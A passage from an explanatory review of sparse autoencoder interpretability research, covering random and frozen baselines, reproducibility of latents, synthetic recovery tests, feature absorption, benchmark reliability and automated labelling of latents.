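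Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so they probably fall between these two cases. The scores would be similar on new data because the information is real. But even at a cosine of 0.56, more than two thirds of the direction's squared length is unrelated to the concept, so other concepts could easily affect the latent too.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how well SAEs do when training can't freely choose their directions. They compared ordinary SAEs with three frozen baselines:

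- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent writes a fixed random direction, and training adjusts the encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each latent's written direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine with the starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder.** Each latent reads a fixed random direction, and training adjusts its threshold and the direction it writes.

They trained the SAEs on residual-stream activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents each, and the Llama SAEs had 131,072. The table shows results for one design, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 160 active latents per token.

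| SAE | Variance explained | Probe accuracy, k = 1 | Probe accuracy, k = 5 | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The editing test, RAVEL, replaces some of the latent values for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A trained mask determines which values to replace. The score averages how often the intended attribute, such as the country, changes and how often other attributes, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.

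Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results using the best baseline for each measure. Frozen SAEs scored 0.69 against 0.72 for trained SAEs on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it.

No single baseline did this well on everything. The frozen decoder was best at probing but much worse at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder was best at editing but much worse at probing. Across layers, models and designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on variance explained. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so the non-significant results are weak evidence that the SAEs were equally good.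 The trained SAE's lead grew when the probe could use five latents. The probe then misclassified about 15% of examples with the trained SAE, compared with 20% with the best baseline.

Random guessing would score 0.50 on the probing tasks, so the frozen decoder still achieved most of the trained SAE's improvement over chance. A high probing score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned the right decoder directions.

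It isn't clear how much of this comes from random directions alone, because a probe uses latent values computed by the encoder, which can still learn when the decoder is frozen. The SAE with a frozen encoder is closer to the random projections in the calculation above. Its single-latent accuracy was 0.64 on layer 12, 0.72 on layer 19 and 0.71 on Llama, compared with 0.72, 0.81 and 0.77 for the trained SAEs. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

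The editing results on the other two layers are less informative. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because the intended attribute would never change and the others would always stay the same. The trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on these layers, so the baselines had almost no improvement to match. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and predicted concepts no better than guessing, but still scored 0.485.

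### How much can a soft-frozen direction learn?

Korznikov and colleagues introduced the soft-frozen decoder baseline after noticing that directions moved little early in training. After 5% of training, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its directions were still close to their starting points. They also calculated that the probability that any of the 73,728 latents could reach a given concept's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the baseline must perform well by combining nearly random directions rather than by finding the concepts' own directions.

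But that calculation is about reaching the concept's direction to within the allowed angle, and a latent can learn a lot about a concept without getting that close. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r has the form

0.8r + 0.6c,

where c is some unit vector perpendicular to r. Training can choose c freely. If c is the concept's direction, the latent's cosine with the concept is 0.6. The best of 73,728 random directions in this space would have a cosine of only about 0.09, so the soft-frozen decoder is far from random.

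The learned part of the directions seems to matter for some tasks. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With a fully frozen decoder and the same kind of random start, it was 0.56. Single-latent probing showed no such trend, with scores of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.67 in the same three setups. The soft-frozen results therefore show that latents can be interpretable and useful for editing without closely matching a concept's direction, but not that directions are just as useful without learning.

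### SAEs on random networks

Another control is to train the SAE normally but randomise the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In others, they kept only the trained word embeddings or used the model as it was before training. They also ran the trained model on random vectors drawn afresh for every token, so that a word had no consistent representation.

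They trained SAEs on the residual stream of each version and had a language model write descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE, which it then used to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text had activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the AUROCs for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while those for the random input vectors were close to chance. Randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively poorly, so the scores seem to distinguish trained networks from randomised ones less well in larger models.

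Part of the explanation may be that a random network still receives structured input. Each word has its own vector, and any given word is absent from most positions in a text. If the input is x = Ds, where s is a sparse list of concept values and the columns of D are the concepts' directions, multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives WDs. This changes the directions but not s, which an SAE may be able to recover. Heap and colleagues also found signs that small random networks with nonlinear layers make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect explains the main result.

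Latents in a random network can therefore be selective for something real, such as a particular word, even though the network has learned nothing. To see whether these latents differed in kind from those in trained networks, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks. In randomised networks it was usually lower, and latents responded to one or a few tokens in every layer. But a wide spread doesn't prove that a latent represents an abstract concept, because the latents for random input vectors also had one.

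Random networks may compare less well with trained ones outside language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language is a special case because rare words often correspond to concepts, whereas useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, aren't necessarily rare. Concepts that can be identified from a single word are therefore poor tests of what a network has learned.

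### Controlling false discoveries

Someone who tests 32,768 latents for a link with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 1,600 to pass even if none has a link. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the latents that carry no extra information about the label. The procedure has four steps:

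1. Record the SAE's latents on 4,096 film-review sentences from a sentiment dataset and keep the 512 with the highest average activation. The SAE reads the residual stream of Pythia-70M.
2. Generate a knockoff for each latent, with the same correlations with the other latents that the original has.
3. Train a logistic regression on all 1,024 variables, with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. For each latent j, subtract the knockoff's absolute weight from the latent's own to get Wⱼ.
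4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and keep the latents with W ≥ t.

An uninformative latent is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents below −t therefore estimates how many of those above t are uninformative. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents exceeded it. At most 11 could have been at or below −0.158, since a twelfth would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

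Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow. The method limits false discoveries but doesn't limit how many informative latents it misses. It also tests whether a latent adds information that the other latents lack, so two duplicates could both fail even if each was perfectly selective.

The guarantee against false discoveries also depends on the knockoffs having the same joint distribution as the latents. Enkhbayar drew them from a multivariate Gaussian distribution, but SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. The experiment used one random seed, and the classifier's reported 77% accuracy was measured on the training data.

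Knockoffs are designed to exclude chance matches, not latents that mix several concepts, so a latent can pass the test without being selective. The latent with the highest W was active on 74% of the sentences, so it must have responded to many positive and many negative reviews. A random direction with partial information about sentiment could also pass.

### Do the same latents come back?

Two frozen decoders with independent random directions would have almost no latents in common, so only learned directions can pass a test of agreement between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same MLP outputs from Pythia-160M, in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximise average similarity, once using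 encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

By this definition, 42% of latents were shared. When nine SAEs were trained, about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%. This fraction fell as the number of latents or the number active at once increased, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty than for those with a fixed number of active latents. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared.

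Paulo and Belrose argue that an SAE is better seen as one useful way to divide the activation space than as a complete list of the network's concepts. Latents that appeared in more runs tended to have better descriptions, but many latents found only once were interpretable too. One latent with no close counterpart responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. A single SAE can miss concepts that another run would have found, so the absence of a latent is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

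But 42% is also far above chance. The best match for a random direction among 32,768 others in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15, well below the required 0.7. Soft-frozen latents would probably fail too. If two started at right angles and both moved as far as possible towards the same concept, their cosine would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The shared latents must therefore have learned much more from the data than the soft-frozen design allows, although both runs may have learned the same mixture of concepts.

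Latents that do not recur across runs may be different axes for the same part of the activation space. In the earlier two-neuron example, one run might return the neurons and another their sum and difference. All four directions lie in the same plane, but no direction from one run has a cosine above 0.71 with any from the other.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this in 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a match in 75% of the other runs, though a match required a cosine of 0.7 only between the directions the latents write. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The directions that best summarised the unstable latents of one run also summarised those of other runs well. However, the unstable latents took up roughly 60% of the dimensions,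 and even two random subspaces of that size would overlap considerably.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable latents did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable latents because those were active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. Unstable latents therefore seem to track surface features of the text more often than stable ones do, much like the latents that Heap and colleagues found in random networks.

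The gains in agreement reported earlier for ConSDL, the method Choi and colleagues proposed, were relative to the average SAE design. Compared with the best design on each measure, the gains were only 1.9% for directions and 13.3% for latent values. High agreement can also be misleading. Without the penalty on similar directions, ConSDL's agreement on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates. On synthetic data, higher agreement between runs was associated with better recovery of the true directions, though Choi and colleagues note that agreement doesn't prove recovery. They tested only small models, so it is unknown whether ConSDL helps at the sizes where Paulo and Belrose found the least agreement.

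Latents can also be unstable within a single SAE. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, recorded which latents were active on a noun such as "shovel" in a short sentence, then added adjectives such as "yellow". This typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents, and adding more adjectives switched off more of them. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so a latent for shovels should stay on. But many of the lost latents had only fallen to near their activation threshold, and automated descriptions of lost latents scored slightly worse than those of latents that stayed on. The adjective may also change how the network represents the noun, in which case some of the instability comes from the network rather than the SAE.

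### A problem with the scores or with the latents?

Korznikov et al. and Heap et al. both present their results as criticism of the scores, and neither claims that SAEs fail to find anything meaningful. A random baseline and a trained SAE may get the same score and still have latents that differ in other ways. Latents from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, and many latents recurred across training runs far more often than expected by chance. A baseline's latents may also be truly selective, especially if its encoder was trained.

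This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't justify conclusions that rely on the scores. If the only evidence for a latent is a description that scored 0.90, and latents from a random network score about as well, there is little reason to think the latent reflects something the network learned. Tests of single latents might still miss concepts that SAEs represent through groups of latents. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers usually name and intervene on individual latents, and that the gaps between trained and frozen SAEs are small even on five-latent probes, though a rise in errors from 15% to 20% is not negligible.

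How much this matters depends on the purpose. A latent that detects Supreme Court citations can help someone search a collection of texts even if a random network would have produced a similar one. When the goal is to explain what a network has learned, the improvement over a suitable baseline is what matters. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new SAE design, with several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap separately for each measure.

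## Tests where the true concepts are known

A random baseline shows how well an SAE can score without learning the right directions, but not whether a trained SAE has learned them. Nobody knows all the directions a language model uses, so researchers generate artificial activations from directions they chose and check whether a decomposition recovers them. They can also use this data to test the benchmarks, by checking whether SAEs that recover more of the true directions score higher.

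### Building activations from known directions

The usual method follows the superposition hypothesis. Researchers choose a direction for each concept, usually at random, and decide which concepts are present in each input and how strongly. They multiply each present concept's direction by the concept's strength and add the results to get the activation, which is all the SAE receives.

Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions:

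x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ.

Here fᵢ is a concept's direction, bᵢ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is a random strength near 1. In one version of the data, every concept was present on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, the rates ranged from about 6% to 3 in a million, because in real SAEs some latents fire far more often than others. Both versions averaged about 20 concepts per input. Earlier synthetic tests mostly used about twice as many concepts as dimensions, which is an easier problem.

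Each of the four SAE designs was trained with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at once. These numbers match the data exactly, an advantage nobody has with a real network.

The task is still close to the limit of what is possible. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) uses a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. When at most k of n concepts are present and their directions are random but known, the concept values can be recovered exactly if the number of dimensions is at least on the order of k ln(n/k). For 20 concepts out of 3,200, k ln(n/k) is about 101, so 100 dimensions may or may not be enough.

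In simulations, Liu and colleagues trained separate SAEs on two random projections of the same concepts, then measured how well a linear regression could predict one SAE's latents from the other's. Above the k ln(n/k) threshold, SAEs trained without labels did nearly as well as SAEs trained on the true concept values. Below it, both did worse. But a regression can combine latents freely, so a good fit doesn't prove that each latent tracked a single concept.

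### Which concepts the SAEs recovered

Korznikov and colleagues compared each true direction with the closest decoder direction in the SAE. When all concepts were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 concepts matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

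TopK's success is surprising because it activates exactly 20 latents on every input, but the true number varied, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, which matches this variation better. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this.

When concepts appeared at uneven rates, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones. Training reduces the average error over all inputs, and a latent for a concept that appears on 1 input in 16 reduces this error far more than one for a concept that appears on 1 in 300,000. The most common 8% of concepts accounted for about 55% of all occurrences and the most common 43% for almost 99%, so TopK missed very few occurrences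 even though it missed most of the concepts.

An SAE can reconstruct activations without the right directions because it has so many directions to choose from. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to any given activation has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so subtracting the activation's projection onto that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Repeating this 20 times, each time with the direction closest to what remains, would remove roughly 90%. An SAE would do worse because its encoder has to select all its latents in one step, but a dictionary unrelated to the true concepts could clearly still reach 67%.

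### How feature absorption works

The concepts in this test were independent, but many real concepts are special cases of others. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that this alone is enough to make an SAE learn latents with unexpected gaps, even when there are fewer concepts than dimensions.

The earlier example of "animal" and "dog" showed that one merged latent costs less than two separate ones. Starting letters work the same way. Let u be the direction for words that start with S and v the further direction for "snake", again of length one and at right angles. An SAE with two latents can represent these words in two ways:

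| Word | Activation | Separate latents: "S", "snake" | With absorption: "S", "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun | u | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| snake | u + v | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| dog | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With absorption, the "snake" latent writes u + v instead of v, so the "S" latent can be zero on "snake". Both versions reconstruct every word perfectly, but the latent values for "snake" add up to 2 without absorption and 1 with it.

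An SAE learns by small adjustments, so it matters that every step between the two versions also pays. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

- The "S" latent reads along u − δv and writes u. Its value is 1 on "sun" and 1 − δ on "snake".
- The "snake" latent reads along v and writes v + δu. Its value is 0 on "sun" and 1 on "snake".
- For "snake", the output is (1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v, whatever the value of δ.

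The reconstruction stays perfect while the total for "snake" falls steadily from 2 to 1. If "snake" makes up a share p of the inputs, the average penalty falls by pδ. Nothing opposes this change, so training continues until the "S" latent no longer responds to snakes. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a penalty on latent values alone. Absorption also lowers the penalty at every step if the penalty multiplies each latent's value by the length of the direction it writes, as in the "animal" and "dog" example.

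Absorption lowers a latent's sensitivity without lowering its precision. Suppose a text contains 1,000 words that start with S, and ten common ones, including "snake", each appear 40 times and have their own latents. If all ten latents absorb the "S" direction, the general "S" latent fires on only 600 words. Its sensitivity is 0.6 but its precision is still 1, so someone who looks only at the words that activate it can't tell that it misses the other 400.

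Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training SAEs with four latents on four concepts represented by perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four concepts when they were independent. But when one concept could appear only alongside a more general one, the latent for the general concept stopped responding whenever the specific concept was present.

Absorption can also be partial. In a test where the general concept varied in strength, its latent had a value of 1.00 when the concept appeared alone and 0.22 when the specific concept was also present. When both were present and the general concept was slightly weaker, at 0.75, the latent did not activate. In another test, the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent fell to 0.67 when both were present. The general latent can therefore weaken even when the specific concept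 sometimes appears without the general one.

### First letters in a real model

Researchers can use spelling to look for absorption in a real model, because a word's first letter is known for certain. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few examples of words and their first letters, followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on the residual-stream activations at the new word, then found the SAE latent whose reading direction was closest to each probe's. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

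No SAE's latents matched the probes' average F1. Latents tended towards high precision and low sensitivity in SAEs with few active latents per token, and towards the reverse in SAEs with many.

One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't respond to "short". A different latent fired on variants of "short". Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. The effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe before setting it to zero. The "short" latent therefore supplied the model with the information that the word starts with S, in place of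 the main latent.

To measure how common absorption was, Chanin and colleagues looked for words where the probe detected a letter but none of that letter's main latents fired. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent affected the model's answer much more than the rest and its direction had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. In 2,304 dimensions, about one random direction in nine would meet the second condition, so most of the evidence comes from the first. The count leaves out partial absorption and cases where absorption is spread across several latents, so they consider it an underestimate.

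They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so adding latents doesn't solve the problem. The method works only up to layer 17 of Gemma's 26, because by then the model has copied the information about the letter to the position where it gives its answer.

Chanin and colleagues suggested several remedies, including penalties designed for hierarchies of concepts. They also noted that comparing the direction a latent reads with the direction it writes might help detect absorption. The "S" latent reads along u − v but writes u, whereas a latent without absorption would read and write the same direction, at least when concepts are perpendicular.

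The Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues published in 2025, is one way to counteract absorption. Its first group of latents must reconstruct each activation on its own. If "S" is in that group and "snake" is in a later one, turning off "S" on snakes makes the first group's reconstruction worse, which training penalizes. Absorption can still occur between latents in the same group. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, also from 2025, includes Matryoshka SAEs. But protecting general latents doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds more of the true concepts. In the synthetic test with uneven rates, the Matryoshka SAE recovered slightly more concepts of medium frequency than the other designs but missed some of the most common ones.

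### A synthetic benchmark with hierarchies

SynthSAEBench-16k (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) adds hierarchies to synthetic data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes its 16,384 concepts, which have random directions. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees, each with a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A concept can be present only if its parent is, and no two children of the same parent can be present together. The concepts outside the trees are independent. A few concepts are much more common than the rest.

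Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four SAE designs on these data. They measured recovery as the average cosine similarity between matching true and learned directions.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| TopK | 100 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
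| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

TopK was again the best. With 20 active latents, it explained almost the same share of the variance as BatchTopK with 100, but its recovery score was 0.15 higher. Every design improved on both measures when it had more active latents, so reconstruction and recovery are related, but two SAEs with the same reconstruction error can differ greatly in how well they match the true concepts.

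These low scores may not be typical of the designs. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the same benchmark, using five designs that included BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, and reported recovery scores between 0.56 and 0.79. He used the benchmark's recommended settings and matched latents to concepts one to one, so either the training or the measure could explain the difference.

### Do benchmark scores track recovery?

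Chanin used his 35 SAEs to audit SAEBench, the collection of tests that many of the earlier comparisons relied on and that he had helped create. He examined six of its scores. Two are versions of k-sparse probing, the standard one with 5 datasets and a newer one with the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. Two others are automated descriptions of latents and RAVEL, the editing test that swaps facts about cities. The last two depend on setting latents to zero:

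- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It removes the N latents that matter most to one classifier and subtracts the average damage to the other classifiers from the damage to that one.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on biased data in which, for example, all the doctors are men. It removes the N latents most strongly associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias comes back.

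The audit, published in May 2026, had three parts. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of s√2. Since he estimated s from only five runs, the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level is

2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93s,

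where 2.78 is the cut-off from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom.

Next, he trained four quite different SAEs and measured their scores at 28 points during training, assuming that a good score should improve as an SAE learns. Finally, he built artificial versions of the probing, TPP and SCR tests from the concepts in SynthSAEBench-16k and calculated the rank correlation between each score and recovery. The other two tests need real language, so he could not check them this way.

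| Score | Value on the Gemma SAE | Smallest reliable difference | During training | Correlation with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 5 datasets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 | rises | 0.70 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 | rises | not tested separately |
| Automated descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 | rises | – |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 | rises | – |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.039 | rises | −0.03 |
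| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 | falls | 0.60 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 | falls for two of four SAEs | 0.65 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 | falls | −0.64 |

Chanin recommends against using TPP and SCR. At its usual setting of N = 10, TPP did not correlate with recovery of the true concepts, and its smallest reliable difference was larger than the score itself. SCR at the same setting correlated well with recovery, but a perfect SAE, built from the true directions and concept values, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With N = 500, SAEs that recovered the concepts better tended to get lower SCR scores.

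The 113-dataset version of probing was the most reliable score overall, which Chanin attributes to its larger number of datasets and more careful choice of the probe's penalty. It also separated the four SAEs better than any other test except reconstruction error and similar measures. The correlation of 0.70 for probing comes from tasks that involve detecting a single concept. For tasks that combine two or three concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 with one latent and above 0.8 with 16. But probing can't distinguish between good SAEs on easy tasks. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single concepts with over 99% accuracy, even though their recovery scores varied widely.

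The scores did much worse at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, changing only how many groups of latents had to reconstruct the activation at each training step. Only 7 of 34 scores differed reliably between the variants, and four of these measured reconstruction or how many latents were ever active. The other three were RAVEL and the 113-dataset probes with one and five latents. For standard one-latent probing, the choice of variant accounted for 5% of the variation in scores and the random training seed for 71%. A different variant scored best with each seed.

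Probing and automated descriptions also test only half of the SAE, because their scores depend on when latents fire and not on the directions the latents write. When Chanin shuffled those directions among the latents, both scores stayed the same, while RAVEL, TPP and SCR scores collapsed. Without TPP and SCR, RAVEL is the only one of the six that tests whether a latent writes the right direction.

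### How large is the gap to the frozen baselines?

The audit helps interpret the small gap between trained SAEs and frozen baselines in one-latent probing. Korznikov and colleagues used the standard version of the test and found that the trained SAE scored 0.721 and the best frozen baseline 0.692. The gap of 0.029 is less than 0.035, so one run of each would not have been enough to tell them apart.

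The comparison is rough, partly because the threshold comes from a single SAE. That SAE is a reasonable match for those of Korznikov and colleagues, since it uses activations from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and has almost as many latents. Chanin also measured the noise on three other SAEs, for which the same formula gives thresholds between 0.012 and 0.024, and the gap would exceed all three.

Korznikov and colleagues also averaged three runs of each SAE, which reduces noise. Chanin's formula then gives a threshold of about 0.020, again less than the gap. However, this threshold covers only randomness in the test, and training results also varied between runs. Chanin's repeated tests had a standard deviation of 0.009, while the scores from Korznikov and colleagues had standard deviations of 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.014 for the baseline. With this larger spread, the gap is about 1.7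 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.02 to 0.08.

A trained SAE could therefore have no advantage, or one almost three times the measured gap. The evidence is stronger for the larger gap with five latents, 0.052, which is about three standard errors and well above 0.012, the smallest reliable difference between single runs.

### From synthetic data to real networks

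Tests on synthetic data are better at exposing a method's failures than at proving that it works. If an SAE misses most concepts even when the data match its assumptions and it has the right number of latents, low reconstruction error on other data can't be evidence that it has found the concepts there. But if it recovers every concept, that only shows that it works when activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. None of these tests includes a concept that occupies several dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. They also can't show whether a real network has a definite list of concepts to recover.

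Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts were independent, and argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. This is plausible for correlations and hierarchies, but real activations may be easier in another way, because they may have more dimensions than their concepts require. If a layer of Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 concepts with 160 present at once, the same numbers as the latents in the researchers' SAEs, the k ln(n/k) rule would require about 980 of the 2,304 available dimensions. The synthetic data had no spare dimensions. Nobody knows how many concepts a real layer has or how many are present at once, so it is unclear which difference matters more.

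It is also uncertain whether TopK's advantage carries over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that it doesn't, because frozen TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma. But according to their own results, these scores can't be used to tell whether an SAE has found the right directions.

A benchmark that looks valid on one synthetic dataset may fail on another, even when the two differ only modestly. The correlation between SCR and recovery fell from 0.65 to −0.10 when Chanin made concepts 1.5 times as common, and rose to 0.90 when he made their strengths more variable. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so the exact figures are uncertain. It also isn't known which of these datasets most resembles a language model.

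Liu and colleagues looked for signs of superposition in real networks by comparing pairs of image models, such as CLIP and DINO. In most cases, one model's SAE latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did, as one would expect if both models stored similar concepts in different overlapping directions. But they had trained the SAEs so that each model's latents could reconstruct both models' activations, and there were twice as many latents as raw coordinates. These choices would probably have given the latents some advantage even without superposition.

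## What people and language models can read from the directions

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real network, so researchers usually interpret a latent by describing what the inputs that activate it have in common. A latent is readable if someone can write a label that predicts when it will activate. Readability is different from selectivity, though the two are easy to confuse. A label can fit a latent's strongest responses and be wrong about the rest, and a latent can be selective for something that no reader thinks of.

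### Labels written by people

A person usually starts with the inputs that activate the latent most strongly, proposes a label and, ideally, tests it on new inputs. Templeton and colleagues did this with a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on a Python function with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". That example alone fitted several labels, including Python errors, typos in general and errors in code. The latent also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme but not on the misspelling in English prose, so it was neither specific to Python nor a general detector of typos. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid arguments, which contain no typo, so the researchers labelled it as a latent for errors in code.

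Liu and Han use a fixed protocol of this kind for ICA components. An annotator reads the strongest examples and, if the pattern is unclear, examples with moderate, near-zero and opposite-sign values. The annotator then writes prompts that should activate the component and similar ones that should not, and revises the label until it fits. One component labelled "after" had a value of −22.7 on "The puppy ran after the ball" and +1.5 when "through" replaced "after". The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, so −22.7 is a strong activation even though it is negative. The positive and negative sides of a component can correspond to different things, so each side gets its own label.

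### Labels written by language models

People can't label millions of latents by hand, so language models do most of this work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe a typical procedure:

1. Show a language model the texts that activate a latent most strongly, some texts from each lower level of activation, and some random texts on which the latent is silent. Ask it what kind of text activates the latent.
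2. Give a language model this description and a new set of texts. Ask it to estimate how strongly the latent responds to the most active token in each text.
3. Score the description by the rank correlation between the estimates and the true levels, which is 1 if the order is exactly right and about 0 if the description is useless.

Some versions test only whether the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of a latent against a proposed label, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text the label cleanly identifies. Because the rated texts all activate the latent, the ratings measure precision on a graded scale.

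### What a label can miss

Labels are least reliable for weak activations. The strongest activations of the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent were almost all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones were also on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, that the latent may respond weakly to related ideas, or that overlapping directions may interfere with one another. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that the strongest examples don't reveal.

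They worry little about this because the strongest activations affect the model most. They also found that setting very weak activations to zero can make a latent more specific without much harm to the reconstruction. However, this can only reduce the number of inputs on which the latent fires, so it may also make the latent less sensitive.

Both kinds of labelling can also overlook inputs that contain the concept but don't activate the latent. Suppose a concept appears in one text in 1,000 and its latent activates on only half of those texts. If we sample 20 random texts that don't activate the latent, there is only about a 1% chance that any contain the concept. The label could get a perfect score even though the latent misses half of the texts that contain the concept. The sensitivity tests by Tian and colleagues, described earlier, avoid this by generating new texts that contain the concept.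 Liu and Han's prompts serve the same purpose, but a few prompts per component can reveal only frequent misses.

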